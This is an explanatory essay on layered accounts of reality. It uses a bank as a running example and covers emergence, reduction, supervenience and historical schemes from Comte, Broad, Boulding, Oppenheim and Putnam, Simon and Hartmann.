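# Levels of reality from matter to narratives, and their use in thinking about AI

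## What does it mean to say that reality has layers?

A layered ontology is an account of what exists that sorts things into a few broad kinds, which philosophers call strata, layers or levels of reality. The kinds are ranked so that each depends on the ones below it and has regularities of its own. One version has five layers: matter, life, minds, societies, and cultural constructs such as laws, money and stories. The number of layers isn't settled. *Explaining Emergence* (Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt, 1997) proposes four as a working hypothesis (physical, biological, psychological and sociological) and places institutions in the sociological level. The German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann also counted four, with society and culture together at the top. The five-layer version separates organised groups from their laws, money and stories.

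In *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, the physicist Ross McKenzie holds that each layer of reality has its own entities and interactions, as well as its own concepts, theories and methods. He introduces the idea with an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi: letters form words, words form sentences, and sentences eventually form novels and poems. The concept of a romantic novel has no meaning at the level of spelling, and a critic can discuss the genre without caring which alphabet the author used.

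### One bank, described five times

Take an ordinary bank and a single event inside it: on a Tuesday morning a loan officer approves a mortgage.

As matter, the event consists of a finger closing a switch, charge moving in a server's memory, toner melting onto paper and air vibrating. A physicist could in principle list the position and motion of every particle in the building. The list would include every material ingredient of the event, but it would describe the carbon in the officer and the carbon in the carpet in the same way.

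A biologist would classify some of that matter as living. The officer's body keeps its temperature steady while exchanging molecules with its surroundings, and it needs sleep and food. If influenza spreads through the branch, approvals slow down, and we can predict this from facts about infection without tracking atoms. But her metabolism looks much the same whether she approves or refuses the loan.

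To explain the approval, we have to mention the loan officer's mind: she believes that the applicant will repay, and she intends to meet her lending target. Describing minds also helps us predict behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* recounts a case from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, rushes to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A physiologist who followed only nerves and muscles would link one way of learning the number to one way of moving a finger, and would miss the generalisation that covers all the other ways. Similarly, loan officers who spot a forged payslip refuse the loan, whatever their neurons are doing.

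A bank is more than the private beliefs of the forty people who work there. A loan officer may approve loans up to a certain sum, and a credit committee decides on larger ones. When the officer resigns, a successor takes over her desk, her limit and her unfinished files. Every employee might leave within fifteen years and the bank carry on. A description of the bank's roles captures this continuity, which a list of the present staff and their thoughts would miss. Emmeche and colleagues make the institution, with its roles, the defining entity of the social level. They do not count a pecking order as an institution, because institutions require language and the members of a society can change them.

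The mortgage itself depends on law and on what other people accept. The officer's signature creates a debt and a claim on a house because a legal system gives signatures that effect, and the seller accepts a figure in an account as payment because other people will accept it too. The bank also depends on its reputation, and losing it can start a bank run. If the regulator, in another city, revokes the bank's licence at noon, the bank is immediately no longer allowed to take deposits, even though its staff, their routines and their roles within the bank are the same as before.

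These are five descriptions of one bank. Emmeche and colleagues call levels "inclusive", meaning that a higher level builds on the lower ones and cannot change their laws. They warn against picturing the levels as running side by side, because a human being would then be several entities (a physical body, a biological body and a psyche), and it would seem miraculous that these were always in the same place.

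They are less sure about the order of the layers near the top. Self-consciousness and institutions both require language and shared understanding, so mind and society may each partly constitute the other. The bank example supports their doubt, because nobody could intend to approve a mortgage in a world without mortgages, so a description of the officer's mind already relies on a description of her society's laws.

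### Four meanings of "level"

The question is hard partly because the word "level" is ambiguous. The philosopher of science Carl Craver argues in *Levels* (2015) that scientists and philosophers use it in many legitimate ways that are only indirectly connected, and that confusion starts when someone applies a conclusion about one use to another. He suggests asking what items the speaker is ranking, what puts one item above another, and what puts two at the same level. Four uses matter most here.

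*Part and whole.* Cells make up the officer, the officer and her colleagues staff the branch, and the branch is part of the bank. Craver points out that this relation gives very little meaning to "at the same level". The only condition is that neither thing is part of the other, so the officer and the Moon count as being at the same level. Parts also don't come in neat tiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives the example of blood, which is nominally a tissue but contains water directly, with no cells in between. A bank likewise has both a steel vault and living staff as parts.

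Things can be ranked by *size*, which only requires measuring them and gives a continuous ranking. This ranking has little to do with the usual order of the sciences. Astrophysicists study far larger objects than economists do, as Craver notes, but it would be odd to rank astrophysics above economics for that reason.

Levels can be based on *control*. A manager is above a clerk because she directs what he does. This is a causal relation between separate things, and it doesn't depend on their size. Craver's example is the sauropod, a huge dinosaur controlled by a tiny brain.

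Layers can be degrees of abstraction, which describe the same thing in different amounts of detail. A bank's balance sheet, its ledger of individual payments and the voltages in its servers can all describe the same accounts. This sense is usually called "level of description". Craver discusses a closely related sense, which he calls levels of realisation, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. What a system computes depends partly on its surroundings. For example, a procedure for subtraction performs a division if the numbers are logarithms.

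The bank shows how far the four rankings can diverge.

| Pair | Part and whole | Size | Control | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and teller | Neither is part of the other | About equal | Chief executive higher | Does not apply: two things |
| Bank and chief executive | Bank higher | Bank larger | Chief executive higher | Does not apply: two things |
| Regulator and large bank | Neither is part of the other | Bank larger | Regulator higher | Does not apply: two things |
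| Balance sheet and payment ledger | Neither need contain the other | Irrelevant | Neither | Balance sheet higher |

The chief executive is part of the bank and also directs it, so she is below it in composition but above it in control. Anyone who argues that wholes control their parts because they are "at a higher level" is confusing these two senses, which are in separate columns of the table.

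The five layers do not match any single column. The relation of part to whole holds from atoms to bodies and again from people to organisations, but a belief is not a whole with bodies for parts, and a statute does not contain the officials who enforce it. Dependence is supposed to order the layers, but it need not pass through every layer in turn. Miller (2024), in *Looking for Levels*, discusses the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's example of an android that has a mind but no biology. If such an android is possible, minds can depend on matter without depending on life. Miller does not think gaps of this general kind ruin the idea of levels. He observes that folders on a computer form a real hierarchy, although a file may sit at any depth in it.

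### Kinds of dependence

*Supervenience* is the weakest of the standard terms for dependence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience and Determination* defines it as a relation between two sets of properties, A and B. The A-properties supervene on the B-properties if two things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The claim covers possible cases as well as actual ones. For example, two economies cannot differ unless the people in them behave differently in some way.

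The revoked licence shows that the choice of base matters. Nothing inside the building changed at noon, so the bank's legal standing does not supervene on the building's contents. It may still supervene on a wider base that includes the regulator, the courts and the public. Under the widest version, global supervenience, any two possible worlds that are alike in every B-respect are also alike in every A-respect.

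Supervenience can also run in both directions, whereas layers require dependence that runs only one way. The area of a square supervenes on the length of its sides, and the length supervenes on the area, but neither is at a higher level. Global supervenience also allows a small difference at the lower level to make any amount of difference at the higher one. If two worlds differ by one misplaced atom, the definition allows one to contain conscious beings and the other none. Nor does supervenience explain why the two sets of facts vary together.

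Much of the one-way character comes from *multiple realisation*, which means that many different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) gives the classic example of monetary exchange, which people can make with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. The physical facts can therefore vary a great deal while the economic fact stays the same.

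*Reduction* is a stronger relation, the explanation or derivation of higher-level facts from lower-level ones. The temperature of a gas, for instance, reduces to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Jerry Fodor set out the strict version that he meant to attack. Let S₁ → S₂ be a law of economics, to the effect that situations of one economic kind bring about situations of another. To reduce it to physics one needs a physical law and two "bridge laws" that pair the economic kinds with physical kinds:

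- S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ (bridge laws)
- P₁ → P₂ (law of physics)

Fodor objects that no suitable P exists for a kind such as "monetary exchange". P would have to cover wampum, banknotes, cheques and every other form of money that the laws of nature permit, and such a mixed list is very unlikely to appear in a law of physics. He was still willing to accept that each particular exchange is a physical event that falls under physical laws, a position he called token physicalism.

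The argument is weaker than it first looks. Temperature is also realised differently in gases, solids and plasmas, yet the Stanford entry on multiple realisability still counts it as a textbook reduction. Kim and others infer that reductions can be local, with a separate one for each kind of structure. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) distinguishes the thesis that physics can explain every single occurrence that the higher sciences explain from the thesis that physics can explain every higher-level law. Fodor's example is a problem for a uniform translation of economics into physics, but much less of a problem for a physical explanation of a single economic event, such as a particular bank transaction.

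*Emergence* is the least precise of these terms. McKenzie uses it for any property of a whole that its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. This definition is too broad to distinguish between two very different claims.

Weak emergence is higher-level behaviour that follows from the lower level but is hard to predict from it or describe in its terms. For example, a simulated market of ten thousand traders, each following a simple rule, may crash on a particular date. The rules and starting positions determine that date, but the only practical way to find it is to run the simulation. Strong emergence involves properties or powers that do not follow from the lower level and its laws, even in principle. The loan officer's anxiety about a doubtful loan would be strongly emergent if even a complete physical account of her brain did not imply that she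 feels it.

Someone who believes in strong emergence can still accept a form of supervenience by holding that extra laws of nature tie minds to brains, so that under our laws the two never vary independently. We therefore cannot decide between the weak and strong claims from supervenience alone, or from the present state of science. Emmeche and colleagues recall that the physiologist Johannes Müller held in the 1830s that nobody would ever measure the speed of a nerve impulse, and that Hermann von Helmholtz then measured it at about 30 metres per second. They conclude that we never know whether an unexplained process is unexplainable or whether someone cleverer could explain it.

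### Two open questions

These definitions leave open whether the layers are real. Emmeche and colleagues believe that levels exist independently of any observer, but admit that the case for any particular list of levels ultimately depends on what we can know. Sceptics such as the philosopher Angela Potochnik argue that nature is too untidy to contain uniform layers, and that talk of levels imposes an order that nature does not have.

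The other question is whether the things a higher-level description refers to really are what it describes them as. Analysts may predict a bank's conduct fairly well by assuming that it wants to reduce its exposure to property and believes that prices will fall. A biologist may do equally well by treating an ant colony as a single animal that forages and defends itself. Concluding that the bank is an agent, or that the colony is an organism, is a further step. Someone could believe that societies are as real as cells and still reject that conclusion.

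## Where did the layered picture come from?

Aristotle arranged living things on a graded scale, with plants at the bottom and humans at the top. In *On the Soul* he based the grades on capacities: plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. Among mortal creatures, the higher capacities depend on the lower ones but not the reverse, so anything that perceives must also feed. Neoplatonist and medieval thinkers later turned the scale into the Great Chain of Being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chain descended from God through angels, humans and animals to plants. It ranked beings by perfection, and those at the top did not need the ones beneath them.

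The French philosopher Auguste Comte ranked sciences instead of creatures. Francis Bacon had already pictured knowledge as a pyramid with levels of generality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science*. Comte's *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830–1842) put the sciences in the order mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, biology and sociology. Each science is less general than the one before it, deals with more complicated phenomena and relies on the results of the earlier ones. For example, physiologists need chemistry, but chemists don't need physiology. Comte did not list psychology separately and divided the study of the mind between biology and sociology. His ranking orders our knowledge, but it does not explain what makes a living thing different from the chemicals in it.

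### The British emergentists

A group of British philosophers and scientists took up that question. Brian McLaughlin's *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) gave them their usual name, the British Emergentists, and traced their tradition back to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). Mill noticed that causes combine in two ways. If one force pushes a ball north and another pushes it east, the ball ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other, so the joint effect is a sum. But when hydrogen and oxygen combine, the water shows no trace of either gas's properties. In 1875 George Henry Lewes called additive effects "resultants" and the others "emergents".

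Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a zoologist and psychologist, built a general account of evolution on this distinction in his Gifford Lectures, published as *Emergent Evolution* (1923). When carbon combines with sulphur, the weight of the compound is a resultant, which a chemist could predict by addition. Some of its other properties are emergent, and Lloyd Morgan thought nobody could have predicted them before seeing a case. He thought the same thing happened when life appeared among chemical systems and when minds appeared among living ones. He drew these levels as a pyramid, which narrows because fewer things are alive than are material, and fewer still have minds.

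Lloyd Morgan held that each level needs the one below it and also affects what happens there. In his terms, mental events "involve" living processes, and living processes involve physical and chemical ones, so there is no mind without life and no life without matter. But the course of physical events in a living body also "depends" on the life in it, and would have been different without that life.

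The pyramid was his diagram of a scheme by the philosopher Samuel Alexander. Alexander's *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920) sets out an order of realities that starts with bare events in space and time, then moves through matter, life and mind to God. Alexander held that we must accept each new quality "with natural piety", because it has no explanation. None of these schemes has a separate layer for society.

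The most careful version of the doctrine came from the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, calls a property of this whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation and in other wholes. A clock has no emergent behaviour, because someone who had never seen one could work out how it runs from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. Silver chloride seemed different, because chemists could study silver, chlorine and every other compound of either, and still have to examine silver chloride itself to learn how it behaves.

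Broad accepted that the parts and their arrangement fix the properties of the whole. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and structure, the result has the properties of silver chloride. But as far as anyone then knew, the law connecting the properties of silver and chlorine to those of silver chloride was "unique and ultimate", meaning that it was not a special case of a general law about compounds. In the terms of the previous section, the properties of silver chloride supervene on its parts and their arrangement, and are also strongly emergent.

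Broad then applied this model to life. A living body is a compound of chemical compounds, and it too may obey laws that biologists can discover only by studying living bodies. Hans Driesch's vitalism explained life by an extra ingredient, the "entelechy", but Broad's theory needed only an extra law at each higher level. Broad objected to Driesch that chemists can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change, whereas nobody can transfer an entelechy from a living man to a corpse.

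### What quantum mechanics took away

McLaughlin restates Broad's claim in terms of forces. Gravity and electromagnetism act between pairs of particles. If the emergentists were right about chemistry, there would also be "configurational forces", fundamental forces that only certain arrangements of particles can exert. The forces between pairs would then not be enough to calculate how an atom in such an arrangement moves, however good the mathematics.

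This was a reasonable hypothesis at the time. Nobody could yet explain why some atoms bond and others do not, and as late as 1909 the chemist Walther Nernst suggested that bonding might involve a natural force somewhat like gravity. In 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate the bond in a hydrogen molecule from the electrical forces between its electrons and nuclei. Quantum chemistry later explained many other bonds, and molecular biology uncovered the structure of DNA. McLaughlin concludes that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for configurational forces. Losing chemistry as an example was a serious setback for the idea of emergence, because Broad had called it the most plausible one.

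McLaughlin still accepts that emergentism is coherent and does not contradict quantum mechanics, since the theory's basic equation could include extra energies that belong only to particular structures. But the emergentists lack evidence that such energies exist.

Consciousness also remains a possible case of emergence, because the explanation of chemical bonding does not affect Broad's argument about it. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see the structure of atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce that ammonia dissolves in water and how it will alter the nerves of the nose. But Broad argued that the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like, or even that it has a smell, without smelling it or being told.

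Even within chemistry the derivation has a gap. The Hamiltonian, the part of the quantum equation that describes a system's energy, depends on which particles are present. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (Scerri, 2024) explains that two compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements have the same Hamiltonian, so a strict calculation gives the same results for both. Broad used such a pair, acetone and propionaldehyde, to show that structure matters. In practice chemists avoid the problem by fixing the positions of the nuclei before they calculate, but this assumes part of the structure they want to derive. It is therefore too simple to say that physics has explained chemistry, though the gap doesn't show that molecules exert forces of their own.

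McLaughlin also claims that science, not philosophical criticism, brought the movement down. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no text from the period in which anyone treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and some writers welcomed it as support. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, argued in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Meanwhile, philosophers were attacking the doctrine directly. In 1926 Stephen Pepper argued that emergent properties either depend fully on their base, in which case they add nothing to it, or are independent of it, which makes the emergentist a dualist. Others asked why the laws of chemistry should be any harder to predict than the laws of motion, since we learn both from experience.

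Broad had a partial answer to the last objection. He agreed that we learn from experience how forces combine, but pointed out that a single rule then covers every new case, whereas chemistry seemed to need a new law for each compound. Pepper's dilemma is harder to answer, and versions of it still dominate the debate about whether higher levels can cause anything. Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about why philosophers lost interest. They deliberately don't address McLaughlin's claim that chemistry needs no configurational forces, but their case is compatible with it.

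### Organisation as the thing to explain

In the same decades, a loose group of biologists called the organicists, including Joseph Woodger and Joseph Needham in Britain and Ludwig von Bertalanffy in Vienna, used levels for a more practical purpose. Mechanists such as Jacques Loeb expected physics and chemistry to explain life completely, while vitalists thought it also required something non-physical. The organicists held that living things differ from non-living ones in their organisation, and that biologists can investigate organisation like anything else.

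Woodger, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes at length, blamed his colleagues' neglect of organisation partly on a vague belief that "only atoms and molecules are 'real'". He also thought they confused two kinds of composition. A chemist can list the elements in a liver, but the list would be the same for a minced liver. A biologist divides the liver into tissues, cells and parts of cells, which work only in certain relations to one another. Woodger counted levels by repeating this division. An organism whose parts were all uniform would have one level of organisation, one whose parts were each an organised system would have two, and so on. In higher organisms the parts also differ in kind at each stage.

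This produced many more levels than the emergentists' physical, chemical, vital and mental ones. It also changed what a level was. Woodger's levels are nested parts of a single organism, unlike the four broad layers Nicolai Hartmann described in Germany at about the same time. Needham connected the levels with a tendency in nature towards greater complexity. Bertalanffy later founded general systems theory, the search for laws that have the same form in different sciences.

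### Boulding's nine levels

The economist Kenneth Boulding worried that specialists could no longer understand one another. In *General Systems Theory* (1956), he proposed a ranking of systems by complexity that might help specialists see what their subjects had in common.

| Level | Kind of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Static framework | Arrangement of atoms in a crystal |
| 2 | "Clockwork" with fixed motions | The solar system |
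| 3 | "Thermostat" that uses information to hold a set state | A furnace with a thermostat |
| 4 | Self-maintaining open system | A cell |
| 5 | Society of cells with a division of labour | A tree |
| 6 | Animal with sense organs and a picture of its surroundings | A dog |
| 7 | Self-conscious human who uses symbols | A person who knows that she will die |
| 8 | Social organisation, a set of roles linked by communication | A bank |
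| 9 | Transcendental system | The "inescapable unknowables" |

Boulding thought that adequate theoretical models reached only "about the fourth level", and he doubted that scientists had even the rudiments of a theory for anything above it. Economists study level 8, but he judged that most social science still used models from level 2 and was just starting to use some from level 3. He still thought such models had some use, since someone who manages an economy is better off knowing some economics. He meant the scheme to stop people from accepting a simple model of a complicated system as final.

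The scheme classifies systems without explaining why there should be nine levels, or why systems at one level should ever give rise to systems at the next. It also mixes kinds of object, such as plants, with ways of describing objects, such as frameworks, which apply to almost anything, including a bank. Boulding could reply that he meant the scheme as a guide to research. He compared it to the periodic table, whose gaps led chemists to look for missing elements. But the comparison is loose, because Dmitri Mendeleev could use the table to predict an unknown element's atomic weight and density, while a gap in Boulding's list shows only that a theory is missing.

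### Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels

Two philosophers gave levels a more exact use two years later. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam wanted to know whether the sciences could one day form a single system based on physics. Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), list six levels, from the bottom up:

1. Elementary particles
2. Atoms
3. Molecules
4. Cells
5. Multicellular living things
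6. Social groups

Oppenheim and Putnam's list was a plan for reduction. On their definition, one theory reduces to another if the second explains every observation the first explains and is at least as well systematised. This is looser than the bridge-law version that Fodor later attacked, because the terms of the two theories need not match one to one. They call a reduction a "micro-reduction" if the second theory deals with the parts of the things the first deals with. For example, a theory of cells would micro-reduce a theory of whole animals if it explained every observation the animal theory explains and was at least as well systematised.

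Micro-reductions can be chained, so if psychology reduces to the theory of nerve cells, that theory to chemistry, and chemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. Oppenheim and Putnam agree that deriving a person's behaviour from particles in one step would be hopeless, but their plan doesn't require it, because the reduction can proceed one level at a time. For the plan to work, there must be a single lowest level, and everything above it must divide completely into things from the next level down.

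Oppenheim and Putnam also saw that reduction could become too easy. If we call an atom "Tran" when it belongs to a transparent substance, we can "explain" why water is transparent by saying that its atoms are Tran. To rule this out, they limited each level to the concepts that scientists already used for things at that level. This makes it an empirical question whether, say, sociology reduces to psychology. They did not think anyone had answered it, and offered the unity of science only as a reasonable assumption to work with.

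The scheme fails as a map of science. Oppenheim and Putnam suggested that the main sciences correspond to the six levels, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that cognitive neuroscience covers several levels at once and that many sciences study the multicellular organism. The rule about parts also fails, because it requires anything at level 5 to divide completely into cells, and some of the water in an animal's blood is outside any cell.

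They had considered untidy objects of this kind. They treated a man in a phone booth as a mixture of a living thing and a lump of matter, and thought that two theories, one for each, would together explain the pair. They could treat blood the same way, as cells plus a solution. That might save reduction, since physics could still explain both ingredients. But it gives up a claim the layered picture depended on, that things at each level are made only of things from the level below. The philosopher William Wimsatt later proposed a looser account, in which levels are places where regularities cluster.

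### Simon's watchmakers

None of these schemes explains why nature should contain levels. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon offered a reason in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He uses "hierarchy" for any system with parts that have parts of their own, whether or not any of them gives orders. He argues that hierarchies form much faster than other complex systems, and illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus.

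Tempus and Hora each make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart completely. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. This takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces. When the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

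Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 pieces in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora finishes an assembly with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of additions needed to get n in a row is

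((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long.

Simon's own figure is 4,000. His shortcut counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is about how much Hora loses when he is interrupted. But nine in ten of his attempts succeed, and those take ten parts. Correcting this doesn't change the argument, and Simon warned against taking the number seriously. The chance of interruption affects the result far more. If it falls to one in a thousand, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora by the corrected calculation. With no interruptions at all, Hora is slightly slower, because he handles 1,110 pieces instead of 1,000.

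The parable's reasoning also applies without a watchmaker. Simon supposes that parts come together by chance and tend to drift apart unless they reach a stable arrangement. Atoms can then build up into molecules, and molecules into larger structures, without starting over each time. Complex things without stable intermediate stages are possible, but they would rarely have time to form. Simon tentatively applies the idea to politics too. When Alexander the Great died, his empire broke into some of the large units from which he had assembled it, rather than into villages.

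The argument assumes that stable intermediate forms exist. It predicts that complex things will usually have parts within parts, but not which levels there will be.

### Near-decomposability

Simon also argued that we can often describe a large system without tracking its smallest parts because many hierarchies are "nearly decomposable." In such a hierarchy, the parts of a subsystem interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the parts of other subsystems.

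His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat moves quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly between rooms. In a building with two rooms of two equal cubicles each, the cubicles might start at 10 and 30 degrees in the first room and at 0 and 20 in the second. After a few hours the first room will be at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 10. After several days the whole building will be close to 15.

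In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist, and in the long run it affects the other only through its average temperature. If the cubicles in the first room had started at 15 and 25 degrees instead, the building's later temperatures would have been nearly the same. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer in each is enough to predict the rest. *Coarse-graining*, the grouping of many detailed states into fewer, less detailed ones, therefore loses almost nothing that matters for prediction in this case. The example also gives a physical reason for multiple realisation, because many different sets of cubicle temperatures lead to the same room temperature.

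Departments in a bank are somewhat like these rooms. Two mortgage officers deal with each other every day, while the mortgage department affects the trading desk mainly through totals, such as the amount of capital it ties up. But the approximation has limits. Simon notes that most industries in an economy trade heavily with only a few others, while household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them.

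Near-decomposability mainly describes hierarchies, and the watchmaker argument is the main reason to expect them. But Simon also explains how differences in the strength of interactions can produce levels. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds. Hydrogen and oxygen use theirs up in forming water, so only weaker forces connect one water molecule with another. Strong bonds therefore make small units, which weaker forces join into larger ones. A similar limit applies to human groups, since a person can hold only one conversation at a time and have only a few close friends.

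Simon admits that hierarchies may also seem common because a complex system in which everything interacted strongly with everything else might be too hard for us to understand, or even notice. He does not try to settle how far the world is hierarchical and how far it only looks that way to us, but he thinks his argument about evolution gives "at least half the truth".

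## How do the layers depend on one another, according to Nicolai Hartmann?

Simon's hierarchies consist of parts inside larger parts, so they do not cover the way beliefs and laws depend on matter. The philosopher Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950) tried to account for that as well. His *New Ways of Ontology* (1953), a short summary of his system, begins with the familiar ascending series of inanimate objects, plants, animals, human beings and societies.

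Hartmann found that the steps of the ladder are not all related in the same way. A human being is also an animal but is not a plant, and a society contains human beings without being one. He therefore also divided the world into four strata that cut across the ladder: the inanimate, the living, the mental and the spiritual. A stone has only the inanimate stratum. A plant also has the living stratum, the higher animals have the mental one as well, and human beings and societies have all four. A society can therefore stand above its members on the ladder without belonging to a higher stratum.

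"Spirit" translates the German *Geist*, which for Hartmann covers thought and will as well as language, law, morality, science and art. His fourth stratum therefore contains society and culture along with the more reflective part of individual minds.

### Strata and categories

Hartmann arrived at four strata by dividing the world in two and then dividing each half. He adopted René Descartes's division between an outer world in space and an inner world without spatial extension, but not the doctrine that body and mind are separate substances. He then split the outer world into inanimate and living things. He split the inner world into contents that belong to one person, such as a toothache nobody else can feel, and contents that do not, such as the German language, which millions of people share and no single speaker knows completely. Hartmann could not explain why there are exactly four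 strata and accepted the number as a fact.

The strata differ in their categories. A category, in Hartmann's sense, is a basic principle that gives things their structure, whether or not anyone has a concept of it, rather than a class for sorting them. Space, time and causality are categories of the inanimate world. Living things add metabolism, self-regulation and heredity, the mental stratum adds pleasure and displeasure, and the spiritual stratum adds thought, will and evaluation. Other categories, including unity and multiplicity, run through all four strata. Hartmann thought philosophers had to draw the list of categories from everyday experience and the sciences, and keep correcting it, because they could not work it out by pure reasoning.

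Hartmann also held that the categories of a layer appear together, because even the simplest organism would die without metabolism or self-regulation. Viruses are a difficult case for this claim, since they have heredity but no metabolism of their own.

Hartmann held that none of the four strata is more real than another. For him, to be real is to exist in time as a particular thing or event that never recurs. A stone, a feeling of shame and a war all meet this condition. If only material things were real, he argued, the events that weigh most heavily on people would be unreal. Depending on something else does not make a thing less real either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann* explains that living things need physical things to exist, but that this does not make physics "more ontologically real" than biology.

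This argument does not rule out reductionism. A reductionist can agree that a war is as real as a stone, and add that the war is real because it consists of physical events. Hartmann therefore needs a separate argument that the higher strata have principles of their own.

### Two relations between strata

Things in a higher stratum can be made of things from the stratum below. Atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, and cells make up a many-celled organism. Hartmann calls this *superformation*. The molecules in a cell keep their mass and still obey the laws of mechanics, but they also take part in metabolism, which no molecule carries out alone. All the categories of the inanimate stratum therefore recur in living things, although some matter little there.

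Hartmann thought that this series stopped at the mind. In his view, a feeling needs a living body but is not made of cells the way an organism is. A person may be aware of her own growth or metabolism, but only as she is aware of other things outside her consciousness. He calls this relation *superposition*, in which the higher stratum cannot exist without the lower one but consists of something new. He found the same relation between the mental and the spiritual. A language needs speakers with mental lives, but their experiences are not parts of the language, and it continues after any one of them dies.

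The break between body and mind depends on the claim that mental processes are not in space, which Hartmann took from Descartes and treated as evident. Someone who thinks a feeling is brain activity will say that the feeling has a location and parts, and that the mind is one more case of superformation. Hartmann could reply that it makes no sense to ask how wide someone's shame is. That is true of shame as a person experiences it, but it doesn't rule out that the shame is also a process in her brain.

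### Following causality up the strata

Hartmann's laws of stratification describe which categories appear in which strata. According to the law of *recurrence*, some categories of a lower stratum reappear in higher ones, and some of these extend further up than others. No category of a higher stratum reappears in a lower one.

| Category | Inanimate | Living | Mental | Spiritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
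| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Space | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Metabolism | No | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious purpose | No | No | No | Yes |

Causality extends to the highest stratum, but it changes from one stratum to the next, as the law of *modification* requires. In the inanimate world, each state of a process is the effect of earlier states and a cause of later ones. The same is true of every chemical reaction in an embryo, but Hartmann thought that an inherited "system of dispositions" also steers these reactions towards the form of the embryo's species. In the mental stratum, causes help to produce a feeling or an impulse but don't fully explain it. Hartmann admitted that he did not know what else helps to produce it.

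Hartmann had a clearer account of purposeful action, which belongs to the spiritual stratum. A person first conceives of an end, then works backwards from it to something she can do now, and finally acts to set off the causes that lead to it. For example, someone who wants to buy a house in five years works back to the deposit, then to the monthly saving, and then to the account she has to open today. Only the third step, acting, is an ordinary causal process in the outer world, but the plan relies on it, because nobody could choose means to an end if actions had no regular effects.

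Purpose is also an example of *novelty*, the law that each stratum has some categories that neither come from the stratum below nor combine categories that do. The law of *distance* adds that these new categories appear in groups, so the strata do not shade into one another. Hartmann allowed that the things themselves might still form an unbroken series from crystals to bacteria, with a new group of categories starting at some point along it.

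Hartmann's claim that causality cannot fully explain how an embryo develops is weaker now than when he made it in the 1940s. Biologists then knew the carriers of heredity only in outline, and he thought that the methods of the time could not reveal how they directed growth. Molecular biologists have since traced many of the steps, and these are chemical causes. Quantum chemistry weakened Broad's claim about silver chloride in much the same way. There is still something new about living things, because a rock has no counterpart to a genome.

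### Strength and freedom

Four more laws describe how the strata depend on one another. According to the basic one, the law of *strength*, lower categories are stronger than higher ones because nothing in a higher stratum can suspend them. For example, a person who steps off a roof will fall whatever she intends.

According to the law of *indifference*, a lower stratum can exist without the higher ones and does not exist for their sake. Most of the universe, for example, contains no life and is not incomplete without it. Hartmann used this law to argue against the idea that the body exists for the soul, or nature for human beings.

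The other two laws limit what the lower strata determine. By the law of *matter*, a lower stratum restricts what can be built from it but does not fix the result, just as the strength and weight of bricks limit an architect's options without determining the design. In superposition, the lower stratum does even less, supplying only the support the higher one needs to exist. By the law of *freedom*, the higher stratum has room for its own structure above the lower stratum, but not inside it. For example, people need a body to have convictions, but human anatomy does not determine which convictions they have.

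Hartmann argued that people change particular things but never the laws those things obey. This was his reply to the objection that the highest stratum seems to have power over the lower ones, since people breed animals and transform the landscape. An engineer who dams a river uses the water's weight but cannot change it. She can use it because the river has no purposes of its own that might conflict with hers.

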